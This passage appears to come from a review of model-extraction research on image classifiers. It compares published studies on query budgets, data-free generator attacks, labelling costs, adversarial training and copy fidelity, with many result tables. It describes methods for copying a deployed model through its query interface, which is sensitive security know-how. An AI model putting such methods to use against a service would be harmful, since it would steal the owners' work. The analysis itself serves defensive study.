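Their target was a small convolutional network, and the substitute had almost the same architecture. They trained the target on four datasets of 28×28 grey images with ten classes each. The copier sent 600,000 images of random black and white pixels, varied the share of white pixels from 1% to 91%, and trained the substitute on the probabilities that came back. The proposed measure is the substitute's accuracy divided by the target's:

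| Dataset | Target accuracy | Substitute accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.0% | 95.9% | 0.97 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 94.8% | 81.2% | 0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.2% | 75.3% | 0.82 |
| notMNIST (letters) | 88.6% | 10.5% | 0.12 |

The order matches how accurately the target learned each dataset. A shortage of some of the ten answers doesn't explain why noise failed on notMNIST. The target predicted its rarest class 3,950 times on notMNIST, but predicted "sneaker", its rarest class on Fashion-MNIST, only 12 times. The notMNIST copy still classified nearly everything as the letter "e".

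The ratio also depends heavily on the kind of noise. In a shorter test on MNIST with 60,000 queries, the substitute reached 11.7% accuracy when each pixel had a random shade of grey, 76.6% when each was randomly black or white, and 98.0% with noise in which neighbouring pixels tended to match. With the same target and dataset, accuracy varied more between these kinds of noise than it had between the four datasets.

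Roberts and colleagues also found that the best amount of matching between neighbouring pixels in the noise was the same for MNIST, KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST but much higher for notMNIST. Part of notMNIST's low score may therefore come from using unsuitable noise. The ratio depends on how well the queries used suit a dataset as well as on how complex the dataset is. It would also be circular to define complexity by how hard a model is to copy and then use it to explain that difficulty.

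### The target as a source of labels

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), the explanation for successful extraction is the copier's data. If the copier already has images like those the target was trained on, the target contributes only labels, and the copier could have bought those elsewhere. Extraction saves money only if

queries × (price per query + cost of each input) < images × (price per label + cost of each image)

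where the right-hand side is what the target's owner paid for training data.

At 2024 prices, labelling the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon, and the images are practically free. An attack that needs 20 million queries would be cheaper than labelling through Amazon only if each query cost less than $0.00012. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the queries would cost $10,000.

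A copier who sends only 3,000 real images can pay up to 80 cents per query, but the copy won't be very accurate. In tests on CIFAR-10, Shafran and colleagues gave the copier a random share of the target's own training images. The copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of those images and 92.1% with 50%, compared with 95.5% for the target.

They then trained substitutes on the same images with three kinds of label: the target's probabilities, its hard labels, and the correct labels from the dataset. The substitutes were about equally accurate, and with 30% of the images they also learned at about the same speed. Results were similar for indoor scenes, bird species, Caltech-256, and MNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another. In the first version of the paper, Shafran and colleagues found that probabilities give a benefit of about 4% when the copier has few images,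 and that this benefit disappears with more images.

If the target is only a source of labels, a model trained on a harder dataset takes more queries to copy for the same reason that the dataset takes more labelled examples to learn. The paper's test of task complexity fits this. With 5% of the training data, the copier could extract a target trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The same share wasn't enough for CIFAR-10 or MNLI, which are harder to learn.

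The size of the target should also make little difference as long as its labels are equally good. Shafran and colleagues copied a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50, all trained on CIFAR-10, and found almost no difference in the accuracy of the copies. The targets' own accuracies were 94.2%, 95.5% and 93.7%, so any two of them must agree on at least 87% of the test images, and the copier was learning from nearly the same training set each time. The experiment is good evidence that size doesn't affect a copy's accuracy when the targets' labels are this similar, but the researchers didn't use it to compare fidelity.

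### Queries that look nothing like the task

Copiers often lack suitable images and send unrelated ones instead. Shafran and colleagues illustrate when this can work, using a target whose decision boundary is a line. If the line is straight across the whole input space, two points on it determine the entire boundary, even if they lie far from any realistic input. If its slope and position are different outside the realistic region, points there don't help the copier find the boundary inside it. Because the copier doesn't know where that region begins, it has to trace every segment, which takes at least six points with one extra segment on each side and ten with two.

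Real networks seem to resemble the simple case often enough for unrelated queries to be useful. The next table shows the accuracy of CIFAR-10 copies when the copier had a small share of the training images and used other images for the rest of a 50,000-query budget:

| Training images available | Other queries | Hard labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | random pixels | 26.4% | 47.2% |
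| 1% | house numbers (SVHN) | 68.1% | 75.3% |
| 10% | random pixels | 81.3% | 82.6% |

Probabilities help a lot when the copier has few real images and its other queries are meaningless, but much less otherwise. Extra queries also help less as the copier's own data improves. They raised accuracy by at most 1.4% for a copier that had half of the training images.

Shafran and colleagues altered the target to check that these gains came from its answers to unfamiliar inputs. Whenever its confidence was below a threshold, the target gave a false answer, chosen so that similar inputs received similar false answers. This made the extra queries much less useful, and some copies were worse than if the copier had sent only real images. Data-free attacks with 20 million extra queries also became less effective.

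The researchers present this as an experiment, not a defence. At a threshold of 90%, the altered target also gave false answers to 16% of genuine test images, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 84.1%.

### Data-free attacks

A copier with no images can train a *generator*, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020), the copier sends each generated picture to the target and the substitute. It trains the substitute to reduce the difference between their answers and the generator to increase it, so the generator keeps producing pictures on which the two networks' answers still differ.

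To train the generator, the copier must know how the target's answer would change if the picture changed slightly. It can estimate this only by sending extra queries, which made up two of every seven queries in the default settings.

Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries to copy a ResNet-34 trained on SVHN, and the copy reached 95.2% accuracy, 99% of the target's. For the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, they used 20 million queries, and the copy reached 88.1%, 92% of the target's accuracy. They chose these budgets in advance, so the results don't show that CIFAR-10 needs exactly ten times as many queries. But a CIFAR-10 copy took about 10 million queries just to reach 85% accuracy, so the difference between the datasets was large.

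Completely random inputs were enough to copy the SVHN target with over 84% accuracy. The researchers concluded that how well extraction works depends largely on how complex the target's task is, and that harder tasks require queries resembling the target's data.

Later attacks have reduced the number of queries and removed the need for probabilities. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, trained two substitutes and a generator that produces pictures on which the two disagree. At least one of them must then be wrong about the target, and the copier can train the generator without extra queries. The attack, MetaDFME, also limits how abruptly the pictures change from one round to the next. It received only hard labels:

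| Dataset | Queries | Target accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share of target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 million | 95.1% | 90.3% | 95% |
| SVHN | 2 million | 96.5% | 95.7% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 95.6% | 85.2% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 million | 77.3% | 56.4% | 73% |

The two CIFAR rows are the most useful comparison because they have the same budget and the same number of training images. The CIFAR-100 copy was less accurate, even relative to its target. The CIFAR-10 target was a ResNet-34 and the CIFAR-100 target was a smaller ResNet-18, but this difference is unlikely to have caused such a large gap. However, the attack recovered less of the target's accuracy on MNIST than on the harder SVHN, possibly because the MNIST attack had a smaller budget.

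Researchers set query budgets partly by convention. *CaBaGe* (2024), another data-free attack, takes its two settings from earlier papers, one with at most 2 million queries and one with more than 8 million. Published budgets may therefore be far larger or smaller than a dataset requires.

The results also vary between studies. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 2020 attack on CIFAR-10 with 30 million queries, the copy reached 59.1%, while Truong and colleagues had reported 89.9%. One possible reason is that the newer experiments didn't adjust the target's inputs to the generator's range of pixel values, because a real copier would rarely know the right range. The gap between the two results is slightly larger than the one between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the table.

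Accuracy can also swing during an attack. In one run of DisGUIDE, the leading earlier method, accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. Without real test images to measure accuracy, an attacker wouldn't know when to stop.

Some recent attacks replace the untrained generator with one already trained on real photographs. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts, to make queries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 targets. Attackers don't have to collect images, but they benefit from the generator's extensive training on what real images look like. An attacker who prompts for a picture of a dog also has a likely label for it before querying the target.

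Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, report useful copies from only 2,000 queries made in a similar way, but their comparison figures are hard to believe. They say the 2020 attack reached 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 queries, but its inventors needed about a hundred times as many to reach 85% accuracy.

### How much of the dataset effect comes from labelling

The labelling account works best when the copier has images like the target's and wants an accurate classifier. It explains why easy tasks take few queries and why the ResNet's depth made no difference. For such a copier, there is little reason to think a harder dataset protects the target except by making the task harder to learn.

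However, the comparison with correct labels, which is the most direct evidence for it, was likely to support it. The copier queried the target with the target's own training images, and a well-trained network labels nearly all of those correctly. The target's hard labels would then be almost identical to the correct labels, and its probabilities would add little because the target would be very confident.

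*ML-DOCTOR* contains a more informative comparison, because the copier tried both training images and new ones. These are the fidelities for the small network:

| Dataset | Queries from the target's training images | New queries from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| UTKFace | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 75.4% | 80.3% |
| STL10 | 52.5% | 66.3% |

The targets made no mistakes on their training images, so copiers using those images received the same labels a careful human annotator would have given. On new STL10 images, about half of the target's labels were probably wrong. The copy trained on these labels agreed with the target on 66.3% of test images, but the target classified only 52% correctly, so the copy must have reproduced some of its mistakes. Correct labels from a human annotator would have produced a less faithful copy. The copier had about 40% more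 new images than training images, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the labelling account is incomplete when the goal is fidelity.

It also fails when the queries have no correct label. House numbers and random pixels belong to no CIFAR-10 class, yet the target's outputs on them improved the copies. With such queries, the dataset also affects how much the target's behaviour on strange inputs reveals about its behaviour on real ones. In the noise experiment, the Fashion-MNIST and notMNIST targets differed by less than four percentage points in accuracy, but their copies kept 82% and 12% of that accuracy, respectively. It is hard to attribute so large a gap to the difficulty of learning the two datasets.

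The effect also depends on which other dataset the copier's inputs come from. Truong and colleagues copied one CIFAR-10 model using images from three other datasets. The best copies reached 93.5% accuracy with CIFAR-100 images, 66.6% with house numbers and 37.2% with MNIST digits. CIFAR-100 images come from the same larger photograph collection as CIFAR-10.

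## Publicly released models and adversarially trained models

Researchers who study extraction usually train their own target models, often many at once and with the same quick training settings. A company selling access to a model has more reason to tune it carefully. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether extraction works as well on networks that other people had trained and released.

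### Attacking models from the internet

The researchers collected 910 image classifiers with downloadable weights, covering 42 datasets and 220 architectures. These include 665 *benchmark models*, most of them trained to be as accurate as possible, and 245 *security models*, released with papers on trustworthy machine learning. Most of the security models come from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They found no released target models from papers on extraction.

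Zhang and colleagues attacked 389 benchmark models in their main experiments. The copier sent each target half of its own training images, received probabilities, and trained a ResNet-18 on the images and probabilities for 30 passes. The ResNet-18 seems to have started from random weights, because Zhang and colleagues attribute Knockoff Nets' better copies of bird classifiers to pre-training.

They mainly report *attack accuracy*, which is the substitute's task accuracy, not its fidelity. The table compares it with the target's accuracy, first as a ratio of averages and then as a correlation across targets. A correlation of −1 would mean that attack accuracy falls exactly linearly as target accuracy rises, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

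| Dataset | Classes | Queries per class (approximate) | Copy's accuracy ÷ target's | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 3,700 | 0.953 | −0.603 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2,500 | 0.796 | −0.693 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 250 | not given | −0.873 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 640 | 0.496 | −0.844 |

On ImageNet, the targets averaged 73.1% accuracy and their copies 36.3%. Copies of bird classifiers were much worse, although the original bird classifiers were about as accurate as the ImageNet targets. The bird dataset has only 5,994 training images, so the copier had about 15 queries per species.

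When the copier sent photographs from ImageNet instead of the target's training images, attack accuracy fell by an average of 19.0% for CIFAR-10 targets, 27.8% for SVHN and 41.7% for CIFAR-100. It also fell by 21.4% for the bird classifiers, even though the copier now had 100,000 photographs, some of them of birds.

More surprisingly, copies of more accurate targets tended to be less accurate within each of the four datasets. Attack accuracy stayed below 40% for most ImageNet targets with an accuracy above 75%.

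### Bad copies and faithful copies of bad models

The CIFAR-10 security models fell into two groups by accuracy. In the more accurate group, target accuracy and attack accuracy were negatively correlated, as in the benchmark models, but more weakly (−0.362). In the less accurate group, the correlation was almost perfectly positive (+0.998).

Much of this apparent reversal follows from the choice of metric. Many of the less accurate targets had copies with high fidelity. If a copy agrees with its target on 95% of test images, their accuracies can differ by at most five percentage points. At that fidelity, the copy of a 50% accurate target must be between 45% and 55% accurate, and the copy of an 80% accurate target must be between 75% and 85% accurate. In this example, attack accuracy rises with target accuracy even though both copies are equally faithful.

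A low attack accuracy can therefore mean either that the copy is unlike its target or that it closely resembles a poor one. The ambiguity is smaller for accurate targets, because attack accuracy and fidelity can differ by no more than the target's error rate. This limit is five percentage points for a CIFAR-10 target with 95% accuracy, but 27 for an average ImageNet target. Zhang and colleagues justify using attack accuracy by citing its correlation of 0.991 with fidelity across all 389 benchmark models. That figure combines five datasets of very different difficulty, so it could be high even if the targets within one dataset ranked differently on the two measures.

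The difference matters because published experiments often use weak targets. In well-known papers on extraction and membership inference, CIFAR-100 targets averaged 69.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for the public benchmark models. Some later papers used CIFAR-10 targets with 77% and 79% accuracy, and one used a CIFAR-100 target with only 20% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to limited tuning, since security researchers often use a single learning rate and batch size for everything.

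Poor tuning can also distort a comparison of architectures, as it may have done in PINCH. If an experiment measures only attack accuracy, a badly trained target can seem hard to copy because its own accuracy is low.

Limited tuning may not fully explain why the security models are less accurate. Most of them come from research on adversarial examples, and some defences against those examples reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The less accurate group may behave differently because of such a defence, poor training, or both. Other experiments have also found that fidelity rises with target accuracy, so the choice of metric can't explain every conflicting result about this relation.

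### The RegNet result

The lowest attack accuracy that Zhang and colleagues single out is 25.6%, roughly 11 points below the ImageNet average, for a copy of RegNetY-320, a convolutional network with about 145 million parameters. They conclude that extraction is ineffective against a target that is too complex.

Size alone is a poor explanation, because the similarly large VGG-16 was among the easier targets in PINCH. Raj and Varma also copied an even larger ViT-L/16 very faithfully, although that target was unusually easy because it shared most of its weights with a public model.

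The target's accuracy fits the result better, given the correlation of −0.844 on ImageNet. But size and accuracy are hard to separate in this collection, because the newer models also tend to be more accurate. Copies of newer models were generally worse, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the targets' higher accuracy may be the reason.

It is still unclear why an accurate target would produce a less accurate copy. The copier sent images from the target's own training set, so a better target should have supplied labels at least as good. If the copy is still worse, the problem probably lies in the scores that come with the labels, or in how the copy learns from them. A very confident target's scores contain little more information than a hard label. Other targets are trained to spread a little probability evenly over the wrong classes, which can hide similarities between classes. Repeating the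 attack with hard labels would help test this explanation.

The substitute's small size may also have limited the results. A ResNet-18 has about 12 million parameters, a twelfth as many as RegNetY-320, and may be unable to reproduce everything the larger network does. However, He and colleagues trained 18-layer networks to about 72% accuracy on ImageNet with the full training set and correct labels. A network of that depth can do far better than 25.6% or the 36.3% average, so the limit probably came largely from how the copier trained it.

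To test whether the substitute was too small, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with WRN-50, a wider and deeper residual network. Attack accuracy fell by an average of 5.8% on SVHN, 29.0% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100. They concluded that larger substitutes don't help, contrary to what Knockoff Nets found. But a larger network may need different settings or longer training, especially when it starts from random weights, and the substitutes in Knockoff Nets were pre-trained. The test also left out ImageNet, where a small substitute is most likely to be a handicap.

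The RegNet result is therefore good evidence that one standard attack fails against one strong target, but it only weakly supports the claim that large or accurate networks generally resist extraction. A better test would be to attack RegNetY-320 using several well-trained substitutes, including one of similar size.

### Changing the boundary but not the architecture

*Adversarial training* is a defence that teaches a network to classify altered images correctly. It makes a useful test for extraction because it changes the decision boundary while leaving the architecture the same. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the side effects of such defences, describe it as a search for the weights θ that minimise

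average over training images of max ℓ(f(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the network with weights θ, x is a training image, y is its correct label, δ is the alteration and ℓ is the network's error. The inner maximum is the error under the most damaging alteration within the limit ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 means each pixel may change by up to 3% of the full range.

Researchers usually approximate this maximum with one of two methods. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error, then changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that does. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind and moves any pixel that exceeds the limit back to it.

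Adversarial training could make extraction easier or harder. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have flatter, more distant boundaries, which should be easier to approximate. But Duddu and colleagues propose that many side effects of defences come from overfitting and memorisation, and note that adversarial training makes membership inference easier. If it does so by increasing memorisation, it could make extraction harder, as the results of ML-DOCTOR suggest.

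### Two experiments with opposite results

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that adversarially trained targets were easier to copy. They attacked MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN targets with Knockoff Nets. For SVHN, the target was a pre-trained ResNet-34, the substitute was a VGG-16, and the queries were ImageNet photographs reduced to 32×32 pixels. They made targets robust by retraining them on the ordinary training images plus altered images generated with FGSM or PGD.

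This produced eight robust SVHN targets, with values of ε from 0.03 to 0.15. All had accuracies between 96.3% and 96.6%, compared with 96.1% for the ordinary target, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the results. The table gives their average fidelity:

| Queries | Ordinary target | Average of eight robust targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5% | 62.3% | +4.8 points |
| 25,000 | 72.0% | 75.6% | +3.5 points |
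| 50,000 | 84.8% | 86.1% | +1.3 points |

Robust targets were easier to copy than the ordinary target mainly when queries were scarce. At 50,000 queries, one of the eight robust targets was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Khaled and colleagues report that accuracy and fidelity improved by up to a factor of 1.2 across their experiments, but on SVHN fidelity improved by at most a factor of about 1.14.

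The SVHN comparison relies on a single ordinary target, and it's unclear how much fidelity would change if that target were retrained with another random seed. The robust targets also had a larger training set, which included the altered images as well as the originals. Ordinary data augmentation might have had a similar effect. Two of the eight rows in the results, one for FGSM and one for PGD, have identical figures at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which may be a copying error.

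In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found the opposite for three small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10:

| Target | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 90.94% | 77.59% | 81.35% | 77.37% |
| ResNet32 | 91.66% | 76.30% | 80.88% | 73.66% |
| ResNet44 | 92.41% | 82.29% | 80.31% | 77.69% |

They suggest that adversarial training makes the target more complex and so harder to copy. However, adversarial training also reduced the targets' accuracy by 10 to 15 points. ResNet32 lost the most accuracy and the most fidelity, while ResNet44 lost the least of both. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with lower accuracy causing the lower fidelity.

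Robust targets were harder to copy in absolute terms, but not clearly harder than one would expect from their mistakes. A classifier that labelled every test image correctly would agree with a target exactly as often as the target was right, which is 90.94% of the time for the ordinary ResNet20 and 77.59% for the robust one. The copies' fidelity was 9.6 points below that level for the ordinary target and only 0.2 points below it for the robust one. Adversarial training lowered ResNet20's accuracy by 13 points but the fidelity of its copies by only 4 points.

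The two experiments also differed in almost every other respect:

| | Khaled and colleagues, SVHN | Zhang, Hu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Query images | unrelated photographs | target's training images |
| Number of queries | 15,000 to 50,000 | about 50,000 |
| Substitute | VGG-16 | same architecture as target |
| Limit ε | 0.03 to 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Change in target accuracy | up by less than half a point | down by 10 to 15 points |
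| Change in fidelity | usually up | down |

The limit ε isn't directly comparable either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues set it to 0.1 but used three PGD steps of 0.01, which can change a pixel by at most 0.03 from its starting value. Unless the search started from a randomly altered image, their alterations stayed well below the limit.

The disagreement more likely comes from the queries, the dataset or the loss of accuracy than from metrics alone, since both groups measured fidelity. The SVHN experiment is better evidence about the boundary itself because accuracy barely changed, but the effect was small and shrank as the number of queries grew.

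### Later evidence

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested adversarial training on census records, the LFW face dataset, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It increased ε from 0.01 to 0.10 and measured how faithfully a substitute copied each robust target. The last column comes from a separate experiment with ordinary targets, so it is only a rough baseline.

| Dataset | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | Ordinary target |
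|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 95.3% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| LFW | 87.9% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 86.8% | 86.5% |

Fidelity rose steadily with ε on three datasets, and Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may make extraction easier by producing more predictable boundaries. Comparing robust targets with ordinary ones gives weaker evidence for this. Fidelity increased fairly consistently only on Fashion-MNIST, and it was lower for every robust census target than for the ordinary one.

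Some of the highest fidelity values probably come from damaged targets. On LFW, target accuracy fell from 81.0% at the smallest ε to 66.0% at the largest. At the largest ε, the copy had the same accuracy as the target and agreed with it almost perfectly. This would be expected if the target had begun giving nearly every face the same label, which would make it trivial to copy. On CIFAR-10, the rise in fidelity at the largest ε is hard to interpret because accuracy was 62.7% with a reported standard error of 15.4 points. Waheed and colleagues acknowledge that weak training could explain the effect, and call for tests with stronger defences and modern architectures.

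### Copies that lose the robustness

A copy can agree with a robust target on most ordinary images and still have a very different decision boundary near them. In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 using 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a pre-trained substitute. The copy agreed with the target on about 82% of test images, but it classified fewer than 2% correctly under AutoAttack, a strong standard test that searches for small image changes that cause misclassification.

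Khaled and colleagues had reported that robustness does transfer to copies, but the two groups probably measured different things. In discussing their result, Khaled and colleagues suggest that images altered to fool the target are less effective against a copy trained on other data. Tests like AutoAttack search for weaknesses in the copy itself, so they check more strictly whether it has gained the target's robustness.

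To copy more of the boundary, Li and colleagues altered each query until the current substitute gave every class nearly the same score, then queried the target for a hard label. The copy had the same 82% agreement but classified 29% of images correctly under AutoAttack. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that needs no real images. It generates images and alters them to make the substitute as uncertain as possible, without requiring equal scores for every class, so the queries spread along more of the boundary. The CIFAR-10 copy was 77.9% accurate on ordinary images and 39.5% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with about 82.6% and 47.9% for the target.

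These results show that ordinary fidelity leaves out much of what adversarial training changes. A robust target may be just as easy to copy on ordinary photographs, but reproducing its behaviour on slightly altered ones takes specially designed queries.

Li and colleagues also varied the target's architecture and training method separately. They compared ResNet-18 with WRN-28-10, a much wider residual network, and PGD training with TRADES, another form of adversarial training. The substitute was always a ResNet-18. These are the final copies' rates of agreement with their targets:

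| Target | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, TRADES | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.3% | 79.6% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 79.4% | 78.3% | 61.1% | 58.2% |

The wider target was harder to copy in all four comparisons, although the ResNet-18 target was easier to copy partly because it had the same architecture as the substitute. Switching a ResNet-18 target from PGD to TRADES training reduced agreement by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100, about as much as switching to the wider architecture, which reduced it by 2.9 and 4.8.

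## A controlled test of target accuracy, architecture and pre-training

To separate the effects of training and architecture, a researcher needs targets that share one property but differ in another. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber trained a small set of such targets for *Attackers Can Do Better* and attacked each one in the same 180 ways.

### Three targets and 180 attacks on each

All three targets classify CIFAR-10 images. Two are ResNet-34s, one trained from random weights and the other from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The third is SimpleNet, a compact convolutional network.

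| Target | Starting weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | random | 5 million | 91.76% |
| ResNet-34 | random | 21 million | 93.61% |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 21 million | 97.14% |

The targets returned only hard labels. The substitute was a SimpleNet, which always started from random weights, or a ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, which always started from ImageNet weights. The queries were images from CIFAR-10, images from CINIC-10 (another collection with the same ten classes), or images generated by Stable Diffusion. There were five budgets, from 1,000 to 45,000 queries, and four ways of choosing the queries, one of them random, for a total of 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 180 combinations. All final measurements used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

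These are the fidelities when the copier sent random CIFAR-10 images and used the target's own architecture:

| Target | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 50.39% | 79.93% | 90.61% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 78.74% | 90.51% | 93.50% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 81.79% | 92.73% | 96.84% |

More accurate targets had more faithful substitutes at every query budget. But the substitute changed along with the target, so the target alone can't explain the 28-point gap between the first two rows at 1,000 queries. The substitute for the scratch-trained ResNet-34 started from ImageNet weights, although its target had not. With a ResNet-18 substitute for all three targets, fidelity at 1,000 queries was 81.31%, 82.50% and 82.68%. Switching targets changed fidelity by less than 1.5 points, while switching the substitute from SimpleNet to ResNet-18 changed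 it by more than 30.

### Right answers and wrong ones

Joint accuracy, J, counts only the images that copy and target both label correctly. The rest of the fidelity F consists of shared mistakes, F − J. If a is the target's accuracy, the copy's agreement splits into two rates:

agreement where the target is right = J / a

agreement where the target is wrong = (F − J) / (1 − a)

The SimpleNet target labelled 9,176 of the 10,000 test images correctly and 824 incorrectly. After 45,000 queries, its SimpleNet copy agreed with it on 9,061 images. Both were right on 8,702 of those, so they shared a wrong label on the other 359. The copy matched 94.83% of the target's correct labels but only 43.57% of its wrong ones. The copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch matched 98.44% of its target's correct labels and 21.13% of its wrong ones, while the copy of the pre-trained ResNet-34 matched 98.18%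 and 51.40%.

A target's right answers are easier to copy than its mistakes because they follow patterns in the images that any competent network can learn. A mistake often depends on chance in training, such as the random starting weights, which the copier can't repeat. Jagielski and colleagues had found that even repeating the training procedure exactly doesn't reproduce a target perfectly. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber add that this randomness mainly affects the target's mistakes.

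An accurate target gives the copier fewer mistakes to match. Overall fidelity is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often the target is right and wrong:

F = a × (rate when right) + (1 − a) × (rate when wrong)

At SimpleNet's rates, correcting 100 of the target's mistakes would add about 51 agreements. If those rates stayed the same, raising the target's accuracy to 97.14% would raise fidelity from 90.6% to 93.4%.

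The SimpleNet substitute's agreement with the pre-trained ResNet-34 target was only 90.33%, slightly lower than with the SimpleNet target. The more accurate target also classifies difficult images correctly, and a substitute that is only 90% accurate can't match it on those, so agreement on the images the target got right fell to 91.7%. A more accurate target is easier to match only when the substitute can learn the task well.

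### Does the target's accuracy cap fidelity?

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber conclude that the target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies. With matched architectures, no copy's fidelity was higher than its target's accuracy.

The definitions don't make the target's accuracy an upper bound on fidelity. Fidelity exceeds accuracy whenever the target's mistakes that the copy repeats outnumber the target's correct answers that it misses. In the paper's results, a ResNet-34 substitute copied SimpleNet with 91.95% fidelity, while SimpleNet's accuracy was 91.76%. The substitute repeated 160 of SimpleNet's mistakes and missed 141 of its correct answers. This difference of 19 images could easily disappear on another test set, but it could not occur at all if accuracy were an upper bound. Given the two models' accuracies, fidelity could have been as high as 95.5%.

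Clearer exceptions come from Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023), in *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*. They trained three targets of different sizes on each of two datasets and copied them from hard labels with a pre-trained 152-layer ResNet:

| Dataset | Target parameters | Target accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 million | 83.6% | 85.18% |
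| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 million | 88.2% | 88.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.6 million | 93.7% | 93.72% |
| SVHN | 0.2 million | 88.5% | 91.06% |
| SVHN | 2.0 million | 92.0% | 92.93% |
| SVHN | 63.6 million | 95.6% | 95.74% |

Fidelity was higher than target accuracy in all six cases. Pape and colleagues measured accuracy on one half of the test set and fidelity on the other, which could explain the tiny differences for the largest targets but is less likely to explain the 2.6-point difference for the smallest SVHN target. Within each dataset, the more accurate targets had more faithful copies. The largest target had over 300 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its size did not visibly protect it from extraction, although it had the same architecture as the substitute.

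One experiment seemed to show a ceiling and the other didn't, probably because their queries came from different sources. Pape and colleagues trained each target on half of the training images and let the copier query the other half, so the target's answers included mistakes that the copy could learn. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber drew their CIFAR-10 queries from the 50,000 training images, which the targets had presumably learned from too. Nearly all the labels would then have been correct, which pushes the copy towards a perfect classifier, whose fidelity would equal the target's accuracy.

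The CINIC-10 results fit this explanation. When the copier switched from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 images, the overall fidelity of the ResNet-34 copy of the scratch-trained ResNet-34 fell from 93.50% to 90.26%, but the share of the target's mistakes that it repeated doubled from 21% to 42%. For the ResNet-18 copy of SimpleNet, that share rose from 23% to 43%. Part of the rise may be coincidence, because a less accurate copy makes more mistakes of its own, and some of them could match the target's. For the ResNet-34 copy of the pre-trained target, the share fell.

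### How much is left for architecture to explain

The next table gives fidelity after 45,000 random queries for every pairing of substitute and target:

| Query images | Substitute | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 91.95% | 93.50% | 96.84% |
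| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet | 86.38% | 85.98% | 81.73% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34 | 88.49% | 90.26% | 93.25% |
| Artificial | SimpleNet | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |
| Artificial | ResNet-18 | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |
| Artificial | ResNet-34 | 80.88% | 77.44% | 76.38% |

The first two targets both started from random weights but have different architectures, and one has four times as many parameters. When a ResNet substitute learned from real photographs, the larger target was easier to copy by 1.6 to 1.8 points. The larger target was also 1.85 points more accurate, which alone could account for almost the whole difference.

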